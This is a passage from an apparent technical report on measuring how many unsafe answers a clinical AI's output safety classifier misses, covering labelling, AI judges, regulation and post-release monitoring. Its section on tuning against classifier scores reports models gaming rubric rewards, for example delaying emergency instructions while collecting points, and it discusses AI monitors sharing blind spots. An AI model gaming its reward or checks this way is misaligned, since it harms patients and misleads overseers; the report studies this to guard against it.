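The stronger guarantee requires more reviews. In the running example, the threshold that misses 5 of 100 unsafe answers stops 491 answers a week, and the one that misses 1 stops 1,491. With only 100 labelled unsafe answers, a hospital might review up to 1,000 more answers a week to be confident about its own threshold. A larger test set narrows the difference, so this hospital would probably do better to label more answers than to review the extra ones every week. Learn Then Test is the more suitable method for a safety case, because the claim concerns one installed classifier rather than an average over many.

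#### What the guarantees leave out

Both methods control the error as the hospital counts it, including any mistakes in the clinicians' labels. If overlooked strokes make up 3 of the 100 unsafe answers, conformal risk control can permit a threshold that misses all three. To prevent this, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe computing a threshold for each type of hazard and using the strictest. At a 5% target, this requires at least 19 unsafe answers of each type.

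The conformal guarantee also requires that the loss never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. The number of unsafe answers that the classifier misses meets this condition. The number that reach patients may not, because tired reviewers approve some of the answers that the classifier stopped. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold raised the number reaching patients from between 14 and 15 a week to nearly 21. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the basic conformal method can fail almost completely for losses that can rise again. Learn Then Test still works, but the hospital would need data on how its reviewers perform at each threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. The first shows that a loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable, and the second shows that this stability controls the risk. The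 guarantee can therefore extend to other losses if the method that chooses the threshold is stable enough.

Both guarantees depend above all on future unsafe answers coming from the same source as the labelled ones. If a hospital knows exactly how the mix has changed, it can reweight the old cases. For unknown changes, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a limit on how much the conformal guarantee can weaken, but that limit adds up a distance for every calibration case. With 100 cases and a distance of 0.001 each, the guaranteed average miss rate rises from 5% to 15%.

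In the earlier example, a model update that removed only easy errors raised the classifier's miss rate from 5% to 25%, so the hospital would have to choose the threshold again. Because the updated model gives only 20 unsafe answers a week, collecting 100 new ones would mean labelling about 50,000 random answers instead of 10,000.

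## Clinician labels as the reference for measuring misses

To measure a miss rate, someone must first decide which answers were unsafe. Clinicians usually make these decisions, called reference labels, by reading the answers. They can disagree, make mistakes, or never see some of the unsafe answers, and any of these problems can change the measured miss rate enough to make it useless.

### When clinicians can disagree and both be right

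*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) separates clinical criteria by what it means when two clinicians disagree. Suppose an AI scribe, software that drafts consultation notes, has to record that a patient should seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note either contains the instruction or it doesn't, so if two clinicians disagree about whether it does, one has made a mistake and a third can settle it. But competent clinicians can disagree for good reasons about whether the note is complete enough.

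For the emergency instruction, a hospital can compare the classifier with the settled label and claim, for example, that it misses 5% of the notes that lack the instruction. For completeness, the hospital can claim only that the classifier's verdicts fall within the range of clinicians' verdicts. If any two clinicians agree on 80% of notes and the classifier agrees with each of them on 80%, it may review notes as well as they do. But it has no miss rate, because nobody has established which notes it should have caught.

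Clinicians sometimes agree well about safety. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, agreement among five raters on the safety of chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease was 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single-rater reliability was lower for accuracy (0.65) and empathy (0.55).

Agreement between clinicians can also be poor. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations by Misrai and colleagues (2026), in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. The urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgments served as the reference.

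The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts also affects which answers count as unsafe. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, eight reviewers examined 50 chatbot answers and gave nine "severe" safety flags to five of them. Four of the five received flags from more than one reviewer. If each reviewer flagged an answer at most once, those four had two flags each and the fifth had one. If one flag is enough to label an answer severely unsafe, 10% of the answers get that label, but under a majority vote none do.

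Instructions to the reviewer can matter even more. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and had AI models look for errors in the notes. They then had one model review 1,295 of these candidate errors, from 115 notes, under two instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject a candidate if rejection was at all defensible, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

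The share of notes with at least one confirmed error was 27.8% (32 notes) under the strict standard and 96.5% (111 notes) under the lenient one. A classifier that flagged exactly those 32 notes would have a miss rate of 0% by the strict standard and 71% by the lenient one. Fox and colleagues state that neither standard gives the true rate. A hospital should therefore publish its written definition of "unsafe" with any miss rate, and should base that definition, as far as possible, on questions with one right answer, such as whether the stated frequency matches the prescription.

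### How 90% agreement can hide every miss

Even with perfect labels, agreement between a classifier and clinicians is a poor measure of safety. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with two sets of 100 notes. In each set, an AI judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. The table adds two standard measures of agreement that correct for chance, Cohen's κ and Gwet's AC1.

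| | Unsafe notes common | Unsafe notes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes | 50 | 5 |
| Unsafe notes caught | 45 | 0 |
| Safe notes flagged | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

When unsafe notes are rare, most of the agreement between the judge and clinicians comes from safe notes that the judge correctly passes. A judge that passed everything would agree with clinicians on 95 of the 100 notes, and its AC1 is higher even though it catches no unsafe notes.

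The same problem appears in real data. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models, used as judges, with expert panels on German clinical texts. One task was to find errors in letters to cancer patients. The median AC1 was about 0.84, but sensitivity to clinically harmful content ranged from 13% to 90%, depending on the model and prompt. The judge with the highest sensitivity had the lowest AC1, 0.52, so a hospital that chose its judge by AC1 would have rejected the one that missed the fewest harmful errors.

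Cohen's κ shows that the judge in the example is useless, but it is unstable when nearly all ratings are the same. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two clinical ratings of 110 chatbot answers each had 98.2% exact agreement but a weighted κ of 0.49, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1. For a safety claim, it is better to report how many answers were unsafe and how many of those were caught.

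### AI judges as a source of labels

Clinicians' time is expensive. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* puts the cost of assessing one answer at $5 to $10 in recent benchmarking studies, so labelling the 10,000 answers the assistant gives in a week would cost $50,000 to $100,000. Many teams use an AI judge instead. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 of which had no validation by human experts.

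AI judges are especially weak at detecting what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to their scribe study, Fox, Markham and colleagues took accurate notes and either removed one fact or added or altered content. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered content but only 50% to 63% for removed facts.

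In use, a judge is given one note, with no intact version for comparison. The best of the four designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with a removed fact and 6.5% of intact notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the omissions with a 6.2% false alarm rate, and another caught 24.6% with a 2.7% false alarm rate.

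All eight designs used the same model with its reasoning switched off. When Fox and colleagues tried two of the designs with a model from another family, one detected about a fifth of omissions with few false alarms. But both designs were still much better at detecting added or altered content.

Judges can also be too lenient. In an evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system by Gershon and colleagues (2026), which Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when the prompt asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In a test set labeled with these pass-or-fail judgments, nearly all the unsafe answers would have been marked as safe.

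Adding judges may not help. In the same evaluation, panels of several models matched physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed more with one another than with physicians. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it judged its own answers, but near the bottom when models from other companies judged them.

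Shared errors are particularly dangerous when the classifier resembles the judge, as with the correlated misses of paired checks. Suppose 80 of 100 unsafe answers are omissions and 20 are wrong statements. An AI judge labels 26 answers unsafe: 18 of the wrong statements and 8 of the omissions. A classifier built on a similar model stops 19 of the wrong statements and the same 8 omissions. Its true miss rate is 73%, but its measured miss rate is at most 4%, because it misses at most one of the 26 answers the judge labelled unsafe.

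AI judges do much better on narrow factual questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges had a sensitivity of at least 96% against a clinician's reading on tasks such as extracting the final diagnosis from a text. Judges can also help as second readers. *Artificial Authority* describes one that caught subtle errors human reviewers had missed, such as wrongly included non-asthma medicines. A hospital could have clinicians examine such disagreements, as long as they also review a random sample of the answers where judge and clinician agreed, in case both made the same mistake.

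### Misses that nobody looks for

If clinicians review only the answers a classifier stopped, they never see its misses, so the measured miss rate is 0% however bad the classifier is. This is verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences which cases get a reference label.

A review of only the alerts a system raised can't measure the alerts it missed. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts, which the system raised when it classified a clinician's documentation as incorrect or harmful. The panel rated 42 of the outputs (4.2%) as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This is useful evidence about the quality of the alerts, but it doesn't show how often the system failed to raise an alert when it should have.

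Using a second AI model to choose cases for review reduces the bias but does not remove it. The estimate of about 85% sensitivity for Ash, the mental-health chatbot, left out the roughly 19,200 conversations that an AI judge had not flagged. If 0.5% of those contained a risk that Ash's classifier had also missed, that would add 96 misses and lower its sensitivity to about 72%. By the rule of three, even finding no risk in a random sample of 600 of these conversations could not rule out a rate of 0.5%.

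The remedy is to label a random sample of released answers. Testers can also target cases and prompts likely to produce unsafe answers, provided they don't use the score to choose them. To test an AI judge, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* selected cases with missing information and prompts that pushed the model to commit to an answer. The selection did not use the judge's verdicts, and the share of answers that a majority of physicians considered unsafe rose to 9.1%.

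Reviewers should not know the classifier's score. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.02 may likewise read the answer less carefully. If reviewers therefore overlooked half of the classifier's misses in the running example, the measured miss rate would fall from 5% to 2.6%.

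Hiding the score from clinicians is not enough if every answer they review is a suspected error. Two clinicians who checked errors for *One note in three* did not know which candidates the AI panel had confirmed or rejected. One judged 29 of 30 to be genuine errors and the other 16 of 16, including all 13 rejected candidates. As Fox and colleagues acknowledge, this could mean that nearly all the candidates were real errors, or that clinicians tend to accept whatever someone asks them to check. Including many unflagged answers would help distinguish these explanations.

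### When 1% of safe answers get the wrong label

Small labelling errors have large effects when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose clinicians correctly label all 100 of the assistant's unsafe answers in a week but wrongly call 1% of the 9,900 safe ones unsafe. Of the 199 answers labelled unsafe, 99 are then actually safe.

If the classifier treats the 99 mislabelled answers like any other safe answers and stops 4% of them, the test looks like this:

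| | Stopped | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe but labelled unsafe | 4 | 95 | 99 |
| All labelled unsafe | 99 | 100 | 199 |

The measured miss rate is 100 out of 199, or about 50%, ten times the true rate. Nearly all of the apparent misses are safe answers that the classifier correctly released. In practice, the mislabelled answers are probably borderline ones that the classifier is also more likely to stop. If it stopped half of them, the measured miss rate would be about 27%, still far above the true rate.

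A hospital that used these labels to set its threshold would do even worse. To miss no more than 5% of the 199 answers, the classifier would have to stop about nine in ten of the mislabelled ones. If the mislabelled answers score like other safe answers, it would also stop about nine in ten of all safe answers, or roughly 9,000 a week.

The opposite mistake, labelling an unsafe answer safe, can make a classifier look better than it is. If clinicians overlook a random fifth of the unsafe answers, the measured miss rate stays at about 5%, because caught and missed answers drop out of the test in equal proportion. But if the errors that are hard for the classifier to detect are also hard for clinicians, a larger share of the missed answers than of the caught ones drops out, and the measured miss rate falls. If clinicians overlooked all five missed answers, it would be zero.

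Having a second clinician check the 199 "unsafe" labels would cost only $1,000 to $2,000, at $5 to $10 each. Suppose the second clinician works independently, also mislabels 1% of safe answers, and overlooks a random 5% of unsafe ones. If an answer counts as unsafe only when both clinicians label it unsafe, the set shrinks to about 95 unsafe answers and one safe one, and the measured miss rate is about 6%. A sample of the "safe" labels needs a second reading too, or nobody will correct the mistakes that make the classifier look better than it is.

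A second reading works only if the two clinicians' errors are independent. If both misread the same vague definition of "unsafe", they will make the same mistakes. One careless reviewer can also make the labels unreliable. The evidence-sufficiency study discarded one set of labels in which a physician had called 87.8% of the answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in the same physician's other set, and had given almost identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers.

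### Tuning the clinical model on the classifier's score

A developer with a working classifier will be tempted to use its scores to improve the clinical model, for example by training the model to write drafts that score low. This training rewards safe drafts, but it also rewards unsafe drafts that the classifier misses.

In the earlier example of the man who keeps dropping things with his right hand, an answer that mentions stroke may score higher than one that blames tiredness, because it contains alarming words. Training would then push the model towards the reassuring but dangerous answer.

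Suppose tuning removes most of the errors that the classifier catches but triples those that it overlooks:

| Unsafe answers per week | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the classifier | 95 | 5 |
| Released | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |
| True miss rate | 5% | 75% |

The classifier now flags 95% fewer unsafe answers. The clinical model has improved and writes 20 unsafe answers a week instead of 100. But three times as many unsafe answers now reach users, because most of the remaining errors are of a kind the classifier misses.

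These numbers are invented, but Abou Mrad and colleagues describe two studies that observed the mechanism in medical models. In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), judges who used a scoring rubric preferred the model trained on rubric scores, but judges without the rubric rated its answers lower for factual correctness. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose reward was the sum of its rubric items, so it could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and regain the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. Neither study measured harm to patients.

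The same thing can happen without any training, because a team that tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the lowest average score also selects for errors the classifier overlooks. In the evidence-sufficiency study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when one AI judge scored the outputs, but by only 13.1 points when the judge came from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

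### What a sealed test set can restore

Supporters of tuning can reply that independent testing solves this problem. The developer sets aside patient questions that nobody uses to develop either the old or the new clinical model. After tuning, both models answer these questions. Clinicians label the answers without knowing the scores or which model wrote them, and the developer releases the new version only if it meets criteria set in advance. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend essentially this procedure.

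The reply is correct in principle. A large enough test of this kind would show that 15 unsafe answers a week now get through instead of 5. But the test has to use new answers. If the developer seals a set of old answers with their labels, the classifier will still miss 5% of them after tuning, because they contain the old model's errors.

The required sample size is a serious practical limit. In the example, about 0.05% of released answers are unsafe before tuning and 0.16% after. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, clinicians would need to label roughly 15,000 released answers from each version, which would cost $150,000 to $300,000 in total. Including more high-risk questions would reduce the number of labels needed, but the developer would have to repeat the labeling for every important change to the clinical model.

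If a new version fails on the sealed set and the developer uses the result to revise it, the set has become part of development and no longer provides an independent test. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), by researchers at FDA, warns of the same problem with benchmarks, where developers may improve performance on one test set at the expense of performance elsewhere. To avoid this, the developer can use fresh questions for each release decision, or limit how much anyone learns from a failed test, for instance by revealing only that the version failed.

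Even a fresh sealed test set uses the hospital's definition of "unsafe", so if that definition does not cover omissions, the test will not detect an increase in them.

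## What medical-device regulators ask before and after release

Device regulators already accept software that scores patients and fails to detect some who are sick. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most went through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

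### Two scored devices that FDA authorized

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. No eye specialist has to confirm the result. The main study enrolled 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, and 819 had complete results. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%).

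The study's results exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. But the 95% interval for sensitivity starts at about 82%, so the study doesn't support a claim of "at least 85%" by the stricter standard used earlier for miss rates.

Two months earlier, the FDA had authorized ContaCT, which looks for a blocked large artery in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. On 300 scans it had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%, and the lower bounds of both confidence intervals were above the 80% target. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a patient whom ContaCT misses waits in the usual queue.

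The FDA attached "special controls" to each type of device. Later products of the same type must also meet these conditions, which require performance testing with confidence intervals but set no minimum sensitivity. Manufacturers of retinal software also need a protocol that describes how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

FDA judged whether IDx-DR, a fixed product with a fixed threshold, did more good than harm. IDx-DR misses about one affected patient in eight, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and a patient with a negative result should return in 12 months. Functional safety standards instead limit the rate of dangerous failures and require measures against design faults.

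An output classifier could in principle meet the same kind of standard, but two differences make the precedents weaker than they look:

- **What a miss leads to.** ContaCT only changes who gets attention first. A classifier that puts drafts in order for a pharmacist who reads all of them would be similar. One that sends unflagged drafts straight to patients would not.
- **Where the cases come from.** Patients' retinas stay the same when the manufacturer updates IDx-DR. The unsafe answers that an output classifier has to catch come from another part of the same product, and an update to that part can change them overnight.

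### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Software that writes free text has no equally clear precedent. In September 2026, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device with generative AI, although UpDoc says its cleared insulin app uses a language model.

On 18 August 2026 FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper. It is not guidance, sets no evidence requirement, and leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it describes. The law firm Covington's alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

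FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would rate a function's risk by how independently it acts and how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving general information, through directing an action, to acting under supervision or fully alone. In FDA's examples, reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the software only supplies information.

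Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that directs an action would not lower the answer's rating. Otherwise, a developer might have an output classifier append that sentence to risky answers and count them as safe.

#### Ten things to test

Before release, FDA would combine benchmarking with what it calls clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists the ten benchmark elements, from which a developer would choose according to the device's use and risk:

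| Element | Examples of what testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger and escalating | Too little and too much escalation, false reassurance |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, but also needless refusals |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence on contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, interactions |
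| Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation and measurement | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions |
| Communication | Plain language, coercive wording, automation bias |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, reworded questions, long conversations |
| Performance in subgroups | Age and other demographics, dialects, literacy levels |
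| Conduct of agents | Safe planning, human checkpoints before irreversible actions |

None of the ten is specifically about an output classifier. FDA would evaluate the finished device as configured for real use, including its guardrails. This is a sensible way to judge what reaches patients, but it can leave the classifier's own miss rate unknown. In the running example, the clinical model produces 100 unsafe answers a week and the classifier misses 5. A device with a better clinical model and no classifier would also release 5 if the model produced only 5 unsafe answers a week. Testing only the released answers would not distinguish the two devices, although only the first depends on a classifier.

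The calibration element is also broader than score calibration, since it concerns whether the device is overconfident and whether it defers to a clinician when it should. A device might do well on it even if its classifier's hidden scores could not be read as probabilities.

Two of the elements would count false alarms as failures. A classifier with a very low threshold would block more of the dangerous answers, but the device would also refuse harmless questions or send healthy people to hospital. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the harms FDA associates with over-escalation, including unnecessary care, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust.

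#### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not predict how a device performs with real users, so FDA describes five further kinds of evidence, in rising order of rigor and exposure for patients. Each could tell a hospital something different about an output classifier:

1. *Retrospective evaluation* runs the device on real past inputs. Clinicians can label the released answers as well as the stopped ones, without risk to anyone.
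2. *Shadow deployment* runs the device alongside normal care and hides its outputs. This gives the hospital's own base rate.
3. *Standardized patient interactions* use trained actors. An actor can describe an unusual stroke a hundred times in a week, which makes rare hazards testable, but somebody has to write the part.
4. *Clinician adjudication* has clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases.
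5. *A prospective study*, sometimes randomized, can show whether patients fare better.

FDA would not require a prospective study for every device, and it asks the public how developers should set sample sizes. It also raises the question of what to compare a device with. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two suggestions, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The choice of comparison could decide whether a device passes. A classifier that misses 5% of unsafe drafts would fail an absolute limit of 1% but would beat a typical pharmacist who misses 10% of the same drafts.

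In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a device-regulation consultant at a law firm, objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Her more serious criticism is that acceptance criteria should come from the design requirements, but FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for generative AI. The same problem arises for an output classifier, because "unsafe" must be defined before misses can be counted. Covington adds that FDA has not said how much evidence it would expect at each position on the risk grid.

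FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers, has been somewhat more specific. According to a summary published by FDA, the committee recommended that premarket evaluation cover repeatability, uncertainty, and the rate and severity of errors, and that it include stress tests. The committee noted that developers who build on another company's model may struggle to provide this information.

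#### AI judges and supervisory agents

FDA wants expert adjudicators to be independent of both the device's sponsor and the model's developer, and would expect the same of a language model used as an adjudicator. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, welcomes this as a way to save labour. It suggests that people could label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and an AI judge could label the rest. In 2024 it had proposed to FDA that engineers and radiologists audit such a judge against an acceptance rate above 95%.

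Requiring a judge to agree closely with human labels would be too weak a standard for rare harms, because the judge could meet it and still miss every unsafe answer. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a sample of 1,000 human-labeled answers would include only about ten unsafe ones, and a judge that caught all ten could still have a true miss rate of 26%. Using a judge that is independent of the developer doesn't ensure independent errors, since judges from different companies can overlook the same omissions.

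FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help monitor devices after release. WSGR, a law firm, reports that FDA has asked the public how to evaluate these agents. FDA's question concerns monitoring a device in use, whereas an output classifier acts before an answer reaches anyone. But both need a known miss rate on the clinical model's real errors, and FDA has not yet proposed a method for measuring it.

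The public had submitted more than 500 comments by the time the comment period closed on 19 October, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to treating patient-facing software as riskier by default. It argues that the important question is whether adequate safeguards apply before an output influences a clinical decision.

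This principle is reasonable, but it depends on what counts as "adequate". If a developer wants a lower risk rating because a classifier checks each answer, FDA would need evidence of what that classifier misses. The Chamber also asks FDA for examples of when shadow deployment gives sufficiently reliable evidence. Such examples would be useful for classifiers too.

### Decision-support, EU and UK rules

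Some clinical models may never come before FDA because, under US law, certain software that supports health professionals is not a medical device. One consideration in FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support is whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

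The relevant check here is the clinician's own review. A pharmacist can review an assistant's doses if it shows the source of each one, but a display of "risk score 0.02" leaves nothing to review, because nobody can retrace how a learned model arrived at that number. The exclusion does not cover advice given directly to patients. The Chamber wants FDA to clarify that safeguards alone should not decide whether software is a device, so a developer should not assume that adding a classifier determines whether its software is one.

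According to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), the FDA compares a device with a proven product, while the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the balance of benefit and risk stays acceptable throughout the product's life. For an output classifier, the EU requirement makes the miss rate in use as important as the one measured before release.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and to design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. The Act therefore allows statistical evidence, but it sets no maximum miss rate. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

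In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run a test programme called the AI Airlock since 2024. Developers and the regulator use it to work out what evidence new kinds of AI device need. The first group of products included a language model that answers from national clinical guidelines and a service that monitors deployed AI for declining performance. The main concern with the language model is that it may make up content. The programme explores methods and does not set a standard for output checks.

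### What a change does to old evidence

FDA counts a new guardrail, prompt or retrieval method as a change to the device, along with a new model. After such a change, the developer could repeat the original benchmarks and compare the results. How much of the old evidence survives depends on which part changed:

| What changes | The old labelled answers | What the hospital must redo |
|---|---|---|
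| The threshold | Still usable if they cover scores on both sides of the new threshold | Recount misses and false alarms from stored scores |
| The classifier | Still usable if nobody used them to build the new version | Score them again, recount, and check calibration |
| The clinical model | Out of date, because they contain the old model's errors | Label new answers |
| The definition of "unsafe" | The texts are usable, but the labels are not | Label the same answers again |
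| The patients or hospital | May have the wrong mix of errors | Label a local sample |

Moving the threshold takes the least work to evaluate. In the running example, stored scores are enough to show that raising it from 1% to 10% would increase the misses from 5 a week to 17. Replacing the clinical model takes the most work, since it required about 50,000 new labels in an earlier example.

FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect when an outside supplier has updated the model. Innolitics proposed repeating a performance test every night. With 100 fixed questions, such a test would quickly reveal a change in how the model writes. But if 1% of answers are unsafe, it would produce about one unsafe answer a night, far too few to show whether the classifier's miss rate has changed.

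#### Change plans agreed in advance

FDA has a procedure for expected changes, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes the changes it wants to make and how it will test them, and once FDA has authorized the plan, it can make those changes without a new submission. Covington traces the first plans to 2020. Afdideh and colleagues list the three parts of a plan, and for a classifier that the developer retrains every three months they might look like this:

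- **Description of modifications:** new training data only, with the same inputs, the same definition of "unsafe" and the same clinical model.
- **Modification protocol:** a test on sealed answers, 208 of them unsafe. The new version may miss at most 5 and stop at most 4% of safe answers.
- **Impact assessment:** an analysis of who could be worse off, such as children if the new data come mostly from adults.

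Five misses in 208 support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 5%. Some good updates will fail, since a new version with a true miss rate of 2% would meet the limit on misses only about three times in four.

Plans work less well for changes to the clinical model, because nobody can describe in advance how a supplier's next language model will differ from the current one. Hall Render points out the same difficulty for prompts and retrieval. A plan could still specify the test a new model has to pass, but the test would need fresh labels for each new model. For other changes, FDA is considering options that range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorization before the change.

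Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the manufacturer documented in advance do not trigger a new conformity assessment. In the US, ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a bill that would let FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The bill is a discussion draft, open for comment until 1 December.

### How long monitoring takes to detect a worse miss rate

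FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a premarket study tests one version of a device on one population, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz notes that FDA has offered similar trades in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

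Whether the trade is wise depends on how fast monitoring works. In the running example, the system releases 9,509 answers a week, 5 of them unsafe. Suppose clinicians audit a random 300 released answers each week, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each. The expected number of misses they find is

300 × 5 ÷ 9,509 = 0.16 a week, or about one every six weeks.

If the classifier's miss rate rises from 5% to 20%, 20 unsafe answers get through each week and patients face four times the risk. The audit finds an average of 300 × 20 ÷ 9,524 = 0.63 of them a week, so the auditors still find nothing in most weeks.

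The hospital therefore has to add up results over time and set the number of misses that triggers an alarm. The table shows three possible rules, assuming that misses occur independently and that clinicians recognize every unsafe answer they read.

| Audit period | Misses that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at a 5% miss rate | Chance of an alarm at a 20% miss rate | Extra unsafe answers released by then |
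|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3 | 3% | 46% | 60 |
| 8 weeks | 4 | 4% | 74% | 120 |
| 12 weeks | 5 | 4% | 87% | 180 |

A fourfold rise in misses could easily go unnoticed for two or three months. Auditing 1,200 answers a week would cut that delay from 12 weeks to 3, but would take 60 hours of clinician time each week.

Other signals are cheaper but less informative:

- **The number of stopped answers.** It would fall from 491 a week to 476, while random variation alone typically moves it by about 22.
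- **Reports of harm.** Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse-event reports on AI devices in FDA's database. The review found that the database cannot capture a gradual decline, because a decline is not an adverse event. Each of the 20 unsafe answers might lead to a report, but only if someone noticed the harm and connected it to the answer.
- **Changes in the inputs.** Software can compare this month's questions with last month's without any labels. It can show that patients are asking about different drugs, but not whether the classifier handles those questions badly.

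If auditors take their 300 answers from the 1,000 a week that score between 0.1% and 1%, they can expect to find 1.2 misses a week, about eight times as many as in a random sample. Part of the audit should stay random to catch new kinds of error.

A supervisory agent could be most useful in monitoring. Suppose a second model reads all the released answers, catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Clinicians would then read about 99 flagged answers a week and find 4 of the 5 misses. Even if the agent shared most of the classifier's blind spots and caught only 10%, it would find one miss every two weeks, three times as many as the random audit, with clinicians reading a third as many answers. The hospital still could not use the agent's findings to estimate the miss rate, because it would not know whether the agent caught 80% or 10%.

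On these figures, the trade FDA is considering looks reasonable for common errors but risky for rare, severe ones. If 1% of released answers had a minor fault, the audit would find three a week, and the hospital would have a good estimate of the fault rate within two months. If one stroke a month were overlooked, a random audit of this size would find about one case every three years.

### AEGIS as a scheme for approving updates

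Detecting a decline in a model's performance is useful only if someone has decided how to respond. Afdideh and colleagues, mostly at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, argue that neither the FDA nor the EU specifies the response. Their scheme, AEGIS, uses fixed rules to turn test results into a decision. They tried it on a sepsis prediction model by simulating 11 rounds of retraining with public data on 20,336 patients from one hospital.

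AEGIS keeps three datasets separate. The training set grows with each round. The "golden" set, here 4,067 patients, never changes, and nobody may use it for training or tuning. The "drifting" set contains data from the newest patients, which is used to test the current model and then added to the training set for the next round.

At each round AEGIS checks the new version in order of severity:

1. *Reject* if its overall performance on the golden set, or any safety measure, is below a fixed minimum.
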